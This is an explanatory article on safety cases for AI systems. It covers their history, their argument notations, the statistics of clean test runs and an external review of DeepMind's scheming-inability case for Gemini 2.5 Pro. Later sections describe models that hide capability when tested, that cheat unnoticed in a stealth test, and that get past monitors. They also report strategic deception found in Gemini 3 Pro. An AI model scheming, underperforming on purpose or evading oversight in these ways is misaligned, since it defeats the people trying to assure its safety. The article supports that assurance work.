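# Safety cases and assurance cases for AI systems: what they are, who reviews them, and why a prototype may lack them

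## What is a safety case, and where did the idea come from?

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British nuclear engineers started writing them in the 1950s. Operators of chemical plants, oil platforms and railways followed, as did the armed forces. In 2024, several groups of researchers proposed that companies building the most capable AI systems write them too. Usually the organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, somebody else checks it, and a person or body with the authority to do so decides whether the system goes into use.

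### The definition, part by part

Most writers define a safety case in words borrowed from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. The ministry's online guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), defines it as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe "for a given ...".

For example, a pharmacy chain might have a chatbot on its website that answers customers' questions about medicines they can buy without a prescription. The system would include the language model, the chain's written instructions for it, the leaflets it draws on, a filter for questions about prescription drugs, and a pharmacist on call for anything the chatbot hands over. The safety case would have to cover all of these parts, because a change to the filter can matter as much as a change to the model.

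The "given application" and "given environment" specify the users, tools, permissions, oversight and surroundings for which the argument holds. An argument that the chatbot is safe for adults with colds, with a pharmacist on call, does not support using it on a children's ward or giving it permission to place orders. This operating context need not be narrow. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) expect that for general-purpose AI it will often be open-ended use by the public, but the safety case's author still has to state it.

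"Safe" means safe enough, since nobody can show that a system carries no risk. The chain must commit to one statement, called the top-level claim, that the rest of the case is meant to establish. For example, it might claim that customers who follow the chatbot's advice run no greater risk of a harmful dose than customers who ask at the counter. The chain then looks for hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to harm. The chatbot might quote an adult dose to the parent of a toddler, or recommend ibuprofen to someone who takes blood thinners. Under British defence practice, every identified risk should be tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". *Explaining “Safety Case”* (Hopkins, 2012) explains to American regulators that, on the leading legal interpretation, this means taking every effective precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk.

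Evidence can be almost anything relevant, including test results, operating history, analysis and expert judgement. Suppose pharmacists graded 2,000 of the chatbot's answers and found three dangerous ones. That result alone doesn't show whether the chatbot is safe, so the pharmacy chain uses the argument to explain why those 2,000 questions resemble what customers ask, why the graders would have noticed a dangerous answer, and how the pharmacist on call would catch errors like the three they found. Engineers often draw such arguments as trees of claims.

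The words "compelling, comprehensible and valid" are the least precise part of the definition. No safety case amounts to proof, and Rushby (2015) points out in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that safety standards give little guidance on how to tell whether a case meets these criteria, so much depends on the reader's judgement. Buhl and colleagues give the reader a starting point, which is to assume that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe.

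A safety case is the oldest kind of assurance case. Other assurance cases have the same structure but a different main claim, which can be about security, environmental harm, fairness or any other property that matters. The pharmacy chain could write one to show that outsiders cannot read customers' health questions, or that people who write poor English get equally good answers.

### What a safety case is not

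AI companies and their critics use several other documents that are easy to mistake for safety cases. They differ in what the author claims and whom the author has to convince.

| Document | What the author claims | Whom the author has to convince |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | This system is safe enough for this use in this setting | A reviewer, then whoever decides on use |
| Evaluation | The model did this well, or behaved this way, on this test | Readers who want to know what the model can do or tends to do |
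| System card | These are the model's test results, safeguards and known limits | Nobody in particular; customers, researchers and the public read it |
| Risk report | Catastrophic risk from our models stands at about this level | The company's leadership and outside critics |
| Audit | The organisation does, or does not, follow a stated procedure or standard | Whoever ordered the audit |
| Certificate | The system met a named standard when the certifier checked | Buyers and regulators who will not repeat the check |

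Evaluations and system cards provide evidence that a safety case can use. A developer who writes in a system card that a model refused 98 per cent of dangerous requests has reported a fact and left the reader to decide whether 98 per cent is enough. In a safety case, the developer has to answer that question. Buhl and colleagues say that showing that the design meets a standard, or that the testers used the best available techniques, is not sufficient unless the author also explains why that makes the system safe enough. They apply the same test to the safety frameworks in which AI companies set out their general policy on dangerous capabilities. A developer who shows that a model stayed below every threshold in the framework must still give reasons to think that models below those thresholds are safe.

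A risk report comes closest to a safety case because it contains an argument for a conclusion about danger. The argument is usually less formal than in a safety case, and it often covers several models at once.

Audits cause more confusion, because an auditor can examine a safety case without asking whether it is any good. Haddon-Cave (2017) is the English judge who investigated the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft and its 14 crew over Afghanistan in 2006. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he complained that audits of military safety cases tended to look at process and not at substance. He quoted a former railway inspector who had told an earlier inquiry that auditors "chase paper trails" and seldom ask whether the case is adequate. The Ministry of Defence tells its project teams to file certificates inside the safety case as evidence. It also warns them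 that a regulator's approval does not relieve them of responsibility for safety.

### From rules to arguments

For most of industrial history, safety meant obeying rules written after accidents. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in the north of England and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Parliament then required two outlets for every seam. Such rules, and the engineering codes that developed alongside them, did a lot of good. Rushby cites figures showing that British boiler explosions fell from 561 in the decade to 1875 to 317 in the decade to 1895, and deaths from 636 to 185, although pressures in factory boilers had risen steeply. Contemporaries credited better design, operation and technology, including rivet holes that were drilled instead of punched. But such rules guard against the kinds of accident that have already happened, so a designer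 with a new kind of machine can obey all of them and still build something lethal.

After the accident at the Windscale reactor in 1957, British nuclear designers began to write accounts of each plant's design and the reasons behind it. Legislation made this compulsory in 1965, and Risktec's *Regulatory reform* traces the requirement to that year's Nuclear Installations Act. These early safety cases were long prose narratives. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American reactor design that relied more heavily on computers, even for emergency shutdown. The engineers working on its safety case realised that they had no good way to fit computer systems into the narrative, so they started to demand an explicit argument that linked the evidence to the safety goals.

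In 1972, a government committee under Lord Robens reported that the people who create a risk should control it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. Two chemical accidents, at Flixborough in England and Seveso in Italy, led European governments to require safety reports from hazardous plants on land. Offshore oil stayed under an older system of work permits and inspections.

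On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, a judge, led the public inquiry. The energy secretary presented the findings to Parliament and said that government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found deficiencies, and that the authorities had prosecuted the operator, Occidental, over some of them (Hansard, 1990). Yet Occidental's senior managers were too easily satisfied that all was well, and the inspection system did too little to examine how the company managed safety. The first of Cullen's 106 recommendations was that the law should require operators to submit a safety case for every installation (quoted in Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*).

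The government agreed. The new regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, and from the end of November 1995 nobody could lawfully run an installation in British waters without a safety case that the Health and Safety Executive, the new regulator, had accepted. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) put the industry's costs to the end of 1995 at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion. BP alone had to assess 28 installations at once, most of them already pumping oil or gas.

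Under a rulebook, an inspector looks for breaches, and an operator that has committed none has nothing to answer for. Under a safety case regime, Hopkins writes, the company has to show the regulator how it looked for hazards, how it assessed the risks and why it chose one control over another, and the regulator accepts or rejects the case. He gives an American example of the rulebook approach, in which the US workplace safety agency proposed in 2009 to fine BP $87 million over its Texas City refinery. BP's lawyers objected, among other things, that the agency had relied on an industry standard for relief valves that was only a "recommended practice" and so not mandatory. That defence would fail under most safety case regimes, because they come with a general duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

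Cullen expected some detailed rules to remain, and Hopkins calls it a misconception that safety cases do away with them. The two differ on whom the case is for. Hopkins describes it as "an argument made to the regulator". Cullen saw it first as a way for a company to assure itself that its operations were safe, and "only secondarily" as a demonstration to the regulator (quoted in Wendes, 1992, *One Company's Experience of Formal Safety Assessment*). Wendes, a BP engineer closely involved in the work, admitted that this order of priorities was hard to keep once the company began guessing what the regulator would want to see.

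The defence sector made the same change in January 2005. According to Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, the revised Defence Standard 00-56 no longer prescribed processes for suppliers and instead called for them to justify their systems with explicit arguments.

### Upkeep, and the three roles

Under the ministry's guidance, a project team opens the safety case at the concept stage, before there is anything to test and while the team is still working out what "safe" will require. It maintains the case through design, manufacture, service and disposal. At milestones such as the start of trials, entry into service or a significant change of use, the team writes a safety case report, which summarizes the state of the case on that date. Officials sign the report rather than the evidence behind it, which is too extensive and changeable to sign. Once the system is in service,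 staff are supposed to keep trying to refute the argument. If they succeed, the team may have to gather more evidence, make repairs or withdraw the equipment. The pharmacy chain would reopen its case when it swapped in a new model, let the chatbot discuss children's medicines or noticed a run of complaints, and it would close the case only after taking the chatbot offline.

In every industry, a safety case involves an author, a reviewer and a decision-maker. The author is usually the developer or operator, who knows the system best and has the most to gain from a favourable answer. The reviewer looks for what the author missed or played down. The decision-maker weighs the case and the review and is accountable for the result. In British defence projects, a contractor often writes the case with help from the people who will use the equipment. A safety committee reviews the report, together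 with an independent safety auditor if the project has one. An official with formally delegated authority signs it and thereby accepts the risks. The duty holder, typically a commander in the front-line service, decides whether to use the equipment. The author may conclude that the system is not safe enough, which is a valid conclusion under ASEMS, but the duty holder still makes the decision on use.

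One body can fill two of these roles. The Health and Safety Executive both reviews offshore safety cases and decides on them. For AI, Buhl and colleagues imagine that a developer's own review team or an outside auditor would review the case, and the board of directors or a regulator would make the decision.

### The proposals of 2024

Safety cases entered the debate about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, largely through three pieces of work in 2024. Clymer and colleagues proposed that developers present "a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm" in a particular setting, and pointed to six British industries that already used the method. The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, adopted the ministry's definition and began a research programme on safety cases. It reasoned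 that because the field moves fast and each developer works differently, each should argue that its own system is safe. Buhl and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then explained how companies and regulators might use safety cases.

Their paper sketches a safety case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free online account can use. They offer it as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness. They define unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of at least one in ten million that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people, and they argue that the model would be unable to do serious harm even if it tried. The case allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, plus a set amount of further training. If the model goes beyond that margin, the case expires and the developer must write a new one.

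Buhl and colleagues preferred safety cases to rules because nobody yet knew which precise measures would make frontier AI safe. Developers held most of the knowledge, so it made sense to give them the burden of showing that their systems were safe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged the drawbacks of this approach. Rules are public and fairly easy to check, while a safety case may be secret, long and technical, and a reviewer can miss the flaws in a poor one.

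AISI acknowledged in 2024 that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the day. It planned to produce sketches of the argument and evidence that a future case might need. Two developers had already written the idea into their policies for more capable models. Anthropic used the name "affirmative cases", and Google DeepMind described a safety case that a red team, a group whose job is to look for flaws in the case, would validate.

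Specialists in older industries have since objected that the AI proposals omit part of the method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that this work concentrates on the moment of deployment, when a developer tests a finished model and reports finding nothing alarming. An aircraft, it argues, is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing. The criticism applies to Clymer and colleagues, who said they were focusing on deployment decisions, but less to AISI's later writing. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe a case that changes as the developer builds the model, and that engineers consult when they decide how to train it or how to respond to a newly discovered way around its safeguards. They concede that they do not yet know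 how to write a full and correct safety case.

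## How is the argument in a safety case built?

A safety case has to link its evidence to one top-level claim and explain each step between them. Suppose the pharmacy chain has repaired its chatbot since its pharmacists found three dangerous answers in 2,000. The pharmacists grade the answers to 3,000 new questions and find no dangerous ones. The chain wants to use this result in one branch of its case to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most one answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous dose.

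That statement is a claim, meaning that it is either true or false. It needs support from three smaller claims, or sub-claims. The first is that the chatbot answered 3,000 questions in a row without giving a dangerous dose. The second is that those questions were an independent random sample of what customers ask. The third is that the pharmacists would have noticed a dangerous dose if the chatbot had given one. The test report supports the first sub-claim, the record of how staff drew the questions supports the second, and the results of a trial in which pharmacists graded answers with planted errors support the third.

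The warrant is the reason the sub-claims together establish the claim above them. Here it is statistical: if more than one answer in 1,000 were dangerous, a clean run of 3,000 would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. The chain also depends on an assumption, which is a statement used without support. Here the assumption is that customers will keep asking the same kinds of question.

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would weaken some part of the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters by the part they attack. If last week's log showed 40 dangerous doses in 10,000 answers, that would rebut the claim. If a pharmacist had skipped half the grading, that would undermine the evidence. If staff had drawn all the questions on weekday mornings, that would undercut the inference, because the test report could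 be accurate and still reveal little about answers given on Saturday night.

### Two ways to draw it

Engineers usually draw such arguments in one of two notations. Adelard, a London safety consultancy, developed Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), which it describes in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* as a simple way to present a safety argument. Researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC)'s *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets out GSN's current rules. The table shows the pharmacy chain's argument in both notations, from the top of the diagram to the bottom.

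| What the chain writes | In CAE | In GSN |
|---|---|---|
| With 95 per cent confidence, at most one answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous dose | Claim | Goal (rectangle) |
| Adults asking about medicines sold without a prescription | Part of the claim's wording | Context, beside the goal |
| Infer the failure rate from a clean run of tests | Argument | Strategy (parallelogram), under the goal |
| A clean run of 3,000 would be rare if the rate were higher | Side-claim, beside the argument | Justification (oval marked J), beside the strategy |
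| Customers will go on asking the same kinds of question | Side-claim that the author marks as an assumption | Assumption (oval marked A), beside the strategy |
| The chatbot gave no dangerous dose in 3,000 answers; the questions were a random sample; the graders would have noticed | Three sub-claims | Three goals, under the strategy |
| Test report; sampling record; results of the grading trial | Evidence, one item per sub-claim | Solutions (circles), one per goal |

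The reasoning is the same in both columns. GSN has more kinds of symbol, and an assumption or context that the author attaches to a goal applies to the whole branch below it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* treats plain claim trees as a simplified version of GSN. Using either notation does not make an argument sound, and SCSC warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that it is true.

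In CAE, the box for the argument is optional. NASA's *Claim-Argument-Evidence Notation Arguments* recommends including it in most cases, but an author may leave it out where the step is straightforward. Feakins and colleagues point to a published template that omits the argument between the evidence and the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. That step is far from straightforward, and a reader of the diagram can't tell why the evidence was considered sufficient.

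### What Assurance 2.0 adds

In many safety cases, the sub-claims strongly suggest the claim above them but don't guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, aim to remove as many of these inconclusive steps as possible.

In their method, the sub-claims and the side-claim together must guarantee the claim above. If the pharmacy chain argues that its chatbot is safe because staff have dealt with overdoses, drug interactions and allergies, the side-claim must be that there are no other hazards. The chain also needs evidence for that side-claim, such as a record of how it searched for hazards. If it cannot yet complete the argument, it adds a side-claim to the diagram that reads "something missing here" as a reminder.

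Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, also separate what a safety case's author measured from what that author would find useful to know. Their example is damaged American aircraft in the Second World War. Surveyors examined only aircraft that came back, so their counts of bullet holes showed where an aircraft could take hits and survive. Among the parts they listed by name, the fuselage had the most holes, at 1.73 per square foot against 1.11 for the engines. Although this made the fuselage seem the best place to add armour, the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting it where there were no holes. An AI model's refusal rate in a test is likewise only a measurement, and whether people outside the test will get dangerous help is a separate claim.

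The reasoning that leads from a measurement to a useful claim is often the same for many systems. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to write it up once, as a theory, and have specialists review it separately so that others can reuse it. The statistics of clean test runs would be one such theory. It depends on conditions, including random questions and sound grading, and anyone who reuses it must show that their tests meet them.

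They also want authors to ask how well the evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. One measure comes from the wartime codebreaker I. J. Good. If C is the claim and E the evidence, its weight is

log [P(E given C) / P(E given not-C)].

If the pharmacists had asked only easy questions, a dangerous chatbot would be as likely as a safe one to produce a clean run. The ratio of the two probabilities would be 1 and its logarithm 0, so the clean run would provide no evidence that the chatbot is safe, however long it was.

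The next step is to search for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to searching for hazards in the system itself. Anyone with a doubt attaches it to a point in the diagram, and the claim there counts as unsupported until the author deals with the doubt. The author can refute it, change the system or the argument, or accept it as too small to matter. Refuted doubts stay on file for later readers who have the same concern. In their 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest asking a separate team to write a counter-case, which needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

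The search for objections can stop when the case is "indefeasible", meaning that the author has considered and answered objections so thoroughly that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Known doubts may remain, as long as somebody has examined each one and consciously decided to accept it.

This standard is hard for any system to meet, and harder for AI. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, say that engineers need to understand almost completely how a critical component behaves, and that this is infeasible when the component learns its behaviour from training. They advise trusting the model as little as possible and guarding it with simpler systems.

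### The main arguments for AI models

Developers can also argue that a model is safe without relying on safeguards. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues described inability arguments (the model is unable to do the harm), control arguments (safeguards would stop it) and trustworthiness arguments (people can trust the model not to do it).

An inability argument holds however badly the model or its users behave. Buhl and colleagues used one in their sketch of an imaginary model, and Google DeepMind has published a real one. The developer works out which abilities the model would need to contribute to the harm and sets a limit for each. Testers then try to get the best performance they can from the model. Buhl and colleagues would also include the experts' reasons for the limits, reports from outsiders who attacked the model, and the forecast behind the allowance for later improvements.

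Barrett and colleagues worked through part of an inability case about cyberattacks, using invented details. They supplied an argument for the same claim that Feakins and colleagues had found without one. In one branch, they concluded that the developer would take the system offline within seven days of a new type of attack. They allowed one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to remove the system. This schedule holds only if nobody loses time between steps, so they included that condition as a side-claim. They cited a successful drill as support for the last step, but noted as a defeater that staff under real pressure may not follow the procedure.

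Another branch starts from the claim that no new type of attack has caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection. The inference that an attack with AI help would not do so either is weak, because the worry is that AI will make attacks worse than they used to be. The branch also relies on taking a system offline, which is a safeguard, so it is no longer an argument about inability. Barrett and colleagues do not present the fragment as a strong argument, and they point out that it counts only financial harm.

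Inability arguments fail when tests understate what a model can do. The testers may be less skilled or less patient than the people who use the model later, and those people may give it new tools or train it further. A model that can tell it is being tested might also perform badly on purpose. Even a sound inability argument holds only until models improve. In early 2025, Barrett and colleagues thought such an argument might still be adequate for cyber misuse with the models of the day, but they expected more capable models to need the other kinds of argument.

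In a control argument, the developer concedes that the model could do the harm but argues that safeguards would prevent it, such as a filter, a monitor, a limit on who has access or a person who reviews what the model does. The most important evidence comes from people who try hard to get past these safeguards. The developer must also show that these testers were at least as capable and well informed as real attackers, that the safeguards run all the time, and that staff respond to alarms quickly enough to prevent the harm. The argument fails if attackers find a method the testers missed, or if one trick defeats several safeguards that share a weakness.

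Bloomfield and Rushby prefer simple guards, but they acknowledge that a guard often has to interpret the same things as the system it guards. For example, a guard has to recognise other vehicles in a self-driving car and interpret the answers of a chatbot. That usually takes another AI system, which then needs its own assurance. They propose layers of guards, each simpler than the one before, down to components that engineers can assure by conventional means.

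A developer needs a trustworthiness argument when the model could do the harm and nothing would reliably stop it. The developer has to show how the model tends to behave, including when misbehaviour would benefit it and seem likely to go unnoticed. Evidence might come from tests of such situations, from how the developer trained the model, and from study of its internal workings. The tests alone carry little weight by Good's measure, because an untrustworthy model that recognised them as tests would behave well too. The ratio of the probability that a trustworthy model passes to the probability that an untrustworthy one does may therefore be close to 1.

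### What 3,000 clean tests establish

The calculation behind the pharmacy chain's figure of one in 1,000 assumes that each answer has the same chance *p* of being dangerous, independently of the others. The chance that *n* answers in a row are all safe is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for small *p* the solution is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean answers, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that.

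Whether 0.1 per cent is good enough depends on how many people use the chatbot. If it answers a million questions a day, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent means 1,000 dangerous answers a day. To bring the bound down to one a day by testing alone, the pharmacists would have to grade three million answers and find no dangerous ones.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if a system completes a run of any length without a failure, and there is no other evidence, the odds that it will complete a second run of the same length without a failure are about even. If the first run was 3,000 questions and the system then receives a million questions a day, the second run takes a little over four minutes.

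Aircraft makers have the same problem on a larger scale. Their critical systems must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion hours, and testing one copy for that long would take about 115,000 years. Regulators can certify aircraft because engineers understand the design well enough to be confident, before testing starts, that it has no critical faults. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers are 95 per cent confident of this, a test without failures can justify confidence in a period of operation about ten times as long as the test. They doubt that this reasoning applies to AI components, because nobody understands those components well enough to have such confidence before testing.

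The chain could add a monitor, a second program that checks each answer before the customer sees it. In trials the monitor catches 90 per cent of dangerous answers, which would cut the 1,000 a day to 100. But this holds only if the monitor's misses are independent of the chatbot's failures. If both programs rely on the same leaflet and it has the wrong dose, the monitor will approve answers it should block. Suppose half of the 1,000 dangerous answers come from shared errors like this, and the monitor catches only 10 per cent of them. Then 450 of those get through. If it still catches 90 per cent of the other half, another 50 get through, so customers see 500 dangerous answers a day, five times as many as the chain calculated.

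The bound of 1,000 a day before monitoring also depends on the sub-claims about the tests. Each row of this table changes one sub-claim and keeps the others fixed.

| What the chain took for granted | What was true | Possible dangerous answers a day, before the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The 3,000 questions were independent | They were 300 questions, each in ten wordings that added nothing new | 10,000 |
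| The graders would notice every dangerous dose | They noticed half | 2,000 |
| The tests covered everything that customers ask about | 2 per cent of real questions are about toddlers, the tests had none, and the chatbot gets one in 20 of them wrong | About 2,000 |

The toddler example is the most worrying, because more tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem. The chain could grade another 30,000 answers, see none about toddlers and report a bound ten times lower. A clean run can also mislead if the chain keeps testing until it gets one and ignores the earlier failures, because almost any system will eventually pass 3,000 tests in a row. In a similar example from the nuclear industry, Bloomfield and Rushby therefore replace the claim "Passed N tests" with one that also rules out any other failures.

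The calculation applies to questions drawn at random, so it does not cover hostile users. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, even someone asking random questions would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one dangerous answer in 1,000 attempts. A determined person would do better by keeping the wordings that almost work and adjusting them. Once a wording works, it may work nearly every time, and other people can copy it. The same person will also look for wordings that the monitor misses, so the monitor's misses will coincide with the chatbot's failures. The argument would need evidence from people who had tried to break the system, because ordinary customers' questions would not provide it.

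### Why multiplying confidence can mislead

An executive deciding whether to release the chatbot may want one number for the author's confidence in the top-level claim. One way to get it is to estimate a probability for each item at the bottom of the tree and multiply them on the way up. Barrett and colleagues tried this on a seven-part fragment of the cyber case and needed 99.3 per cent confidence in every part to reach 95 per cent overall. With 95 per cent in each part, overall confidence would be about 70 per cent, and a full case has many more parts.

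Multiplying the confidence in each step is right for some arguments. In the seven-day branch, detection, revision and removal must all succeed, and each depends on the one before. Barrett and colleagues put their confidence in these steps at 48, 81 and 56 per cent, which multiply to about 22 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) checked this example in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* and agreed that the product was exact.

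They also show how badly multiplying confidences can go wrong in other cases. Three sub-claims held with 90, 85 and 80 per cent confidence give 61 per cent when multiplied together. But if each is an independent reason to believe the same thing, so that the conclusion is in doubt only if all three fail, multiplying the doubts of 10, 15 and 20 per cent leaves 0.3 per cent doubt, or 99.7 per cent confidence. If each sub-claim covers an equal and separate share of the risk, the overall confidence is their average, 85 per cent. An author who needs all three to be true but doesn't know how they are related can add up the doubts, which leaves a cautious 55 per cent.

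Multiplying confidence values also rewards authors for leaving out evidence. Every factor below 1 lowers the product, so deleting a branch and its evidence can raise the final figure. Bloomfield and Rushby rightly reply that a deletion usually leaves a gap in the logic, which the author then has to repair, but the calculation doesn't reveal that gap.

Multiplying doubts can instead overstate confidence, because reasons that look independent may share a weakness. Two reasons that each give 49 per cent confidence together give 74 per cent if they are independent, but the correct figure could be as low as 49 per cent if they overlap. The chatbot and the monitor have this problem because they share a faulty leaflet.

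Practitioners tend to distrust such figures. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and one positively. Bloomfield and Rushby once proposed multiplying confidence but no longer recommend it for general use. They now choose a formula that fits how the sub-claims are related, and use the results mainly to compare arguments and find weak spots. When a decision depends on a particular number, they advise putting that number in the claim itself, as the pharmacy chain did with its figure of one in 1,000, so that the author has to support it with evidence.

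## What does an external reviewer check?

An external reviewer checks whether the argument in a safety case holds and whether it is strong enough for the decision it is meant to support. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of one such review. The review examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Stephen Barrett also led the 2025 work on the invented cyberattack case. His co-authors on the review include Robin Bloomfield, who devised Assurance 2.0 with John Rushby.

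### DeepMind's argument

A DeepMind team led by Mary Phuong published the argument in May 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerns two abilities. Situational awareness is a model's ability to work out and use the relevant details of the setting it runs in. Stealth is its ability to get around the people and programs that watch it. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

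1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need at least basic situational awareness and also the stealth of a top human.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

For the first premise, DeepMind considered a model used inside the company that sabotages the company's code, research or decisions. It reasoned that oversight of human employees has stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI model under similar oversight would need to be as skilled as those few to succeed.

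The second premise rests on five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives an example of each. In one stealth test, the model works as a customer support agent that must close as many tickets as possible. Breaking the rules is faster, but a second program occasionally checks for violations and penalises them, so the model scores best by working out when it can cheat unnoticed. In one situational awareness test, a setting limits how much the model can write at a time. The model can finish its task only if it notices the limit and changes the setting.

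### The first reading

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Their combined expertise covered system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. Reviewing other systems may require other skills. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) recommends that government buyers who review a supplier's assurance case invest in ethical and legal skills as well as technical ones.

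The team studied the method first. Each member then read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down doubts before discussing them, so that nobody's first impression would steer the others. They tried to show that the system is not safe, as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson advises. People who write a safety case tend to notice evidence that they are right, and a reviewer who starts from the opposite position can correct for that.

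These first notes contained many of the concerns that the team developed over the next six weeks, and the reviewers could already tell that the case was incomplete. Reviewers with more experience in AI, testing and safety assurance spotted more. The team never fully explored a few of its early doubts. For example, DeepMind presents its case as an inability argument, but the first premise relies on human oversight, which is a safeguard, so the case is partly a control argument. DeepMind also treats scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, when a model might manage it some of the time.

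### Pinning down the claim

The structured review began with the purpose of the case. A research paper that tries out a new form of argument can leave gaps that would be unacceptable in a document used to decide whether to deploy a model. Barrett and colleagues could not tell which kind of document DeepMind had written. Google cited the case in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that the case played some part in the decision to release the model. Yet Google described its approach to misalignment as exploratory in its September 2025 safety framework. Each reviewer guessed at DeepMind's purposes, and their combined list had 14, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation.

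Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, according to Fortune (2025). The paper came out in May, but DeepMind could have run its tests before the launch.

Google has relied on the argument since then. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google wrote that it attached no "explicit risk acceptance criteria" to these tests. The same report describes how outside testers found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances", which Google concluded was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, treats a model that reaches none of the company's capability levels as an acceptable risk, and one of those levels now concerns stealth and situational awareness. An argument of this kind can now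 help to clear a model for release, whatever DeepMind's was for in 2025. That supports the reviewers' choice to judge DeepMind's argument by the standard for a deployment decision.

The reviewer next checks the case's scope, meaning which risks it covers and which it leaves to other safety cases. Google's framework dealt separately with misuse, misalignment, and models that speed up AI research. An attack by someone using a scheming model would fall under both misuse and misalignment. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind meant to cover such an attack, or harm that a model causes by mistake.

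The reviewers then looked at the wording of the top-level claim. In DeepMind's diagram, the claim is that "AI model X" in "deployment Y", neither of which is specified, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The paper's text mostly limits the claim to severe harm through scheming, and the abstract uses the more cautious phrase "almost certainly incapable". The reviewers understood the broad wording to be deliberate, because DeepMind expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. But the evidence is about scheming, and the broad claim also covers a model that openly causes severe harm while pursuing the wrong goal.

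DeepMind also did not define severe harm, having written in another paper that this was for society to decide. The reviewers replied that until society does, a developer has to state what scale of harm its safety case covers, because nobody can review a claim whose main term is undefined. They used a New York AI law and a British government scale to define severe harm as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

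A reviewer also needs a description of the system. DeepMind's paper did not make clear whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also the software, memory and tools around it. The reviewers described the system as 11 components, including the people who set tasks and approve results, the software that assembles instructions and strings actions together, stored memories from earlier sessions, the access rules, the monitors and the staff who respond to emergencies. By their account, DeepMind's tests examined only the language model. The other components can make up for what the model lacks. For example, a model that cannot work out where it is running may find the answer in its instructions or stored notes. A series of actions that each look harmless to a monitor may also cause harm together.

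The operating context was just as unclear. DeepMind wrote that its case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by only its own researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Search, Android and Gmail. The reviewers also wanted to know which teams would use the model, what it could do without approval, and who could stop it.

Finally in this group of checks, the reviewer looks at how long the case stays valid. DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors over the following four months, but named no measurable sign that would show it had stopped holding. The reviewers wanted such signs because Google was working to improve the abilities that, according to the argument, the model lacks. Customers want models that plan well, understand what people are thinking and know their surroundings, and a scheming model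 would need the same skills.

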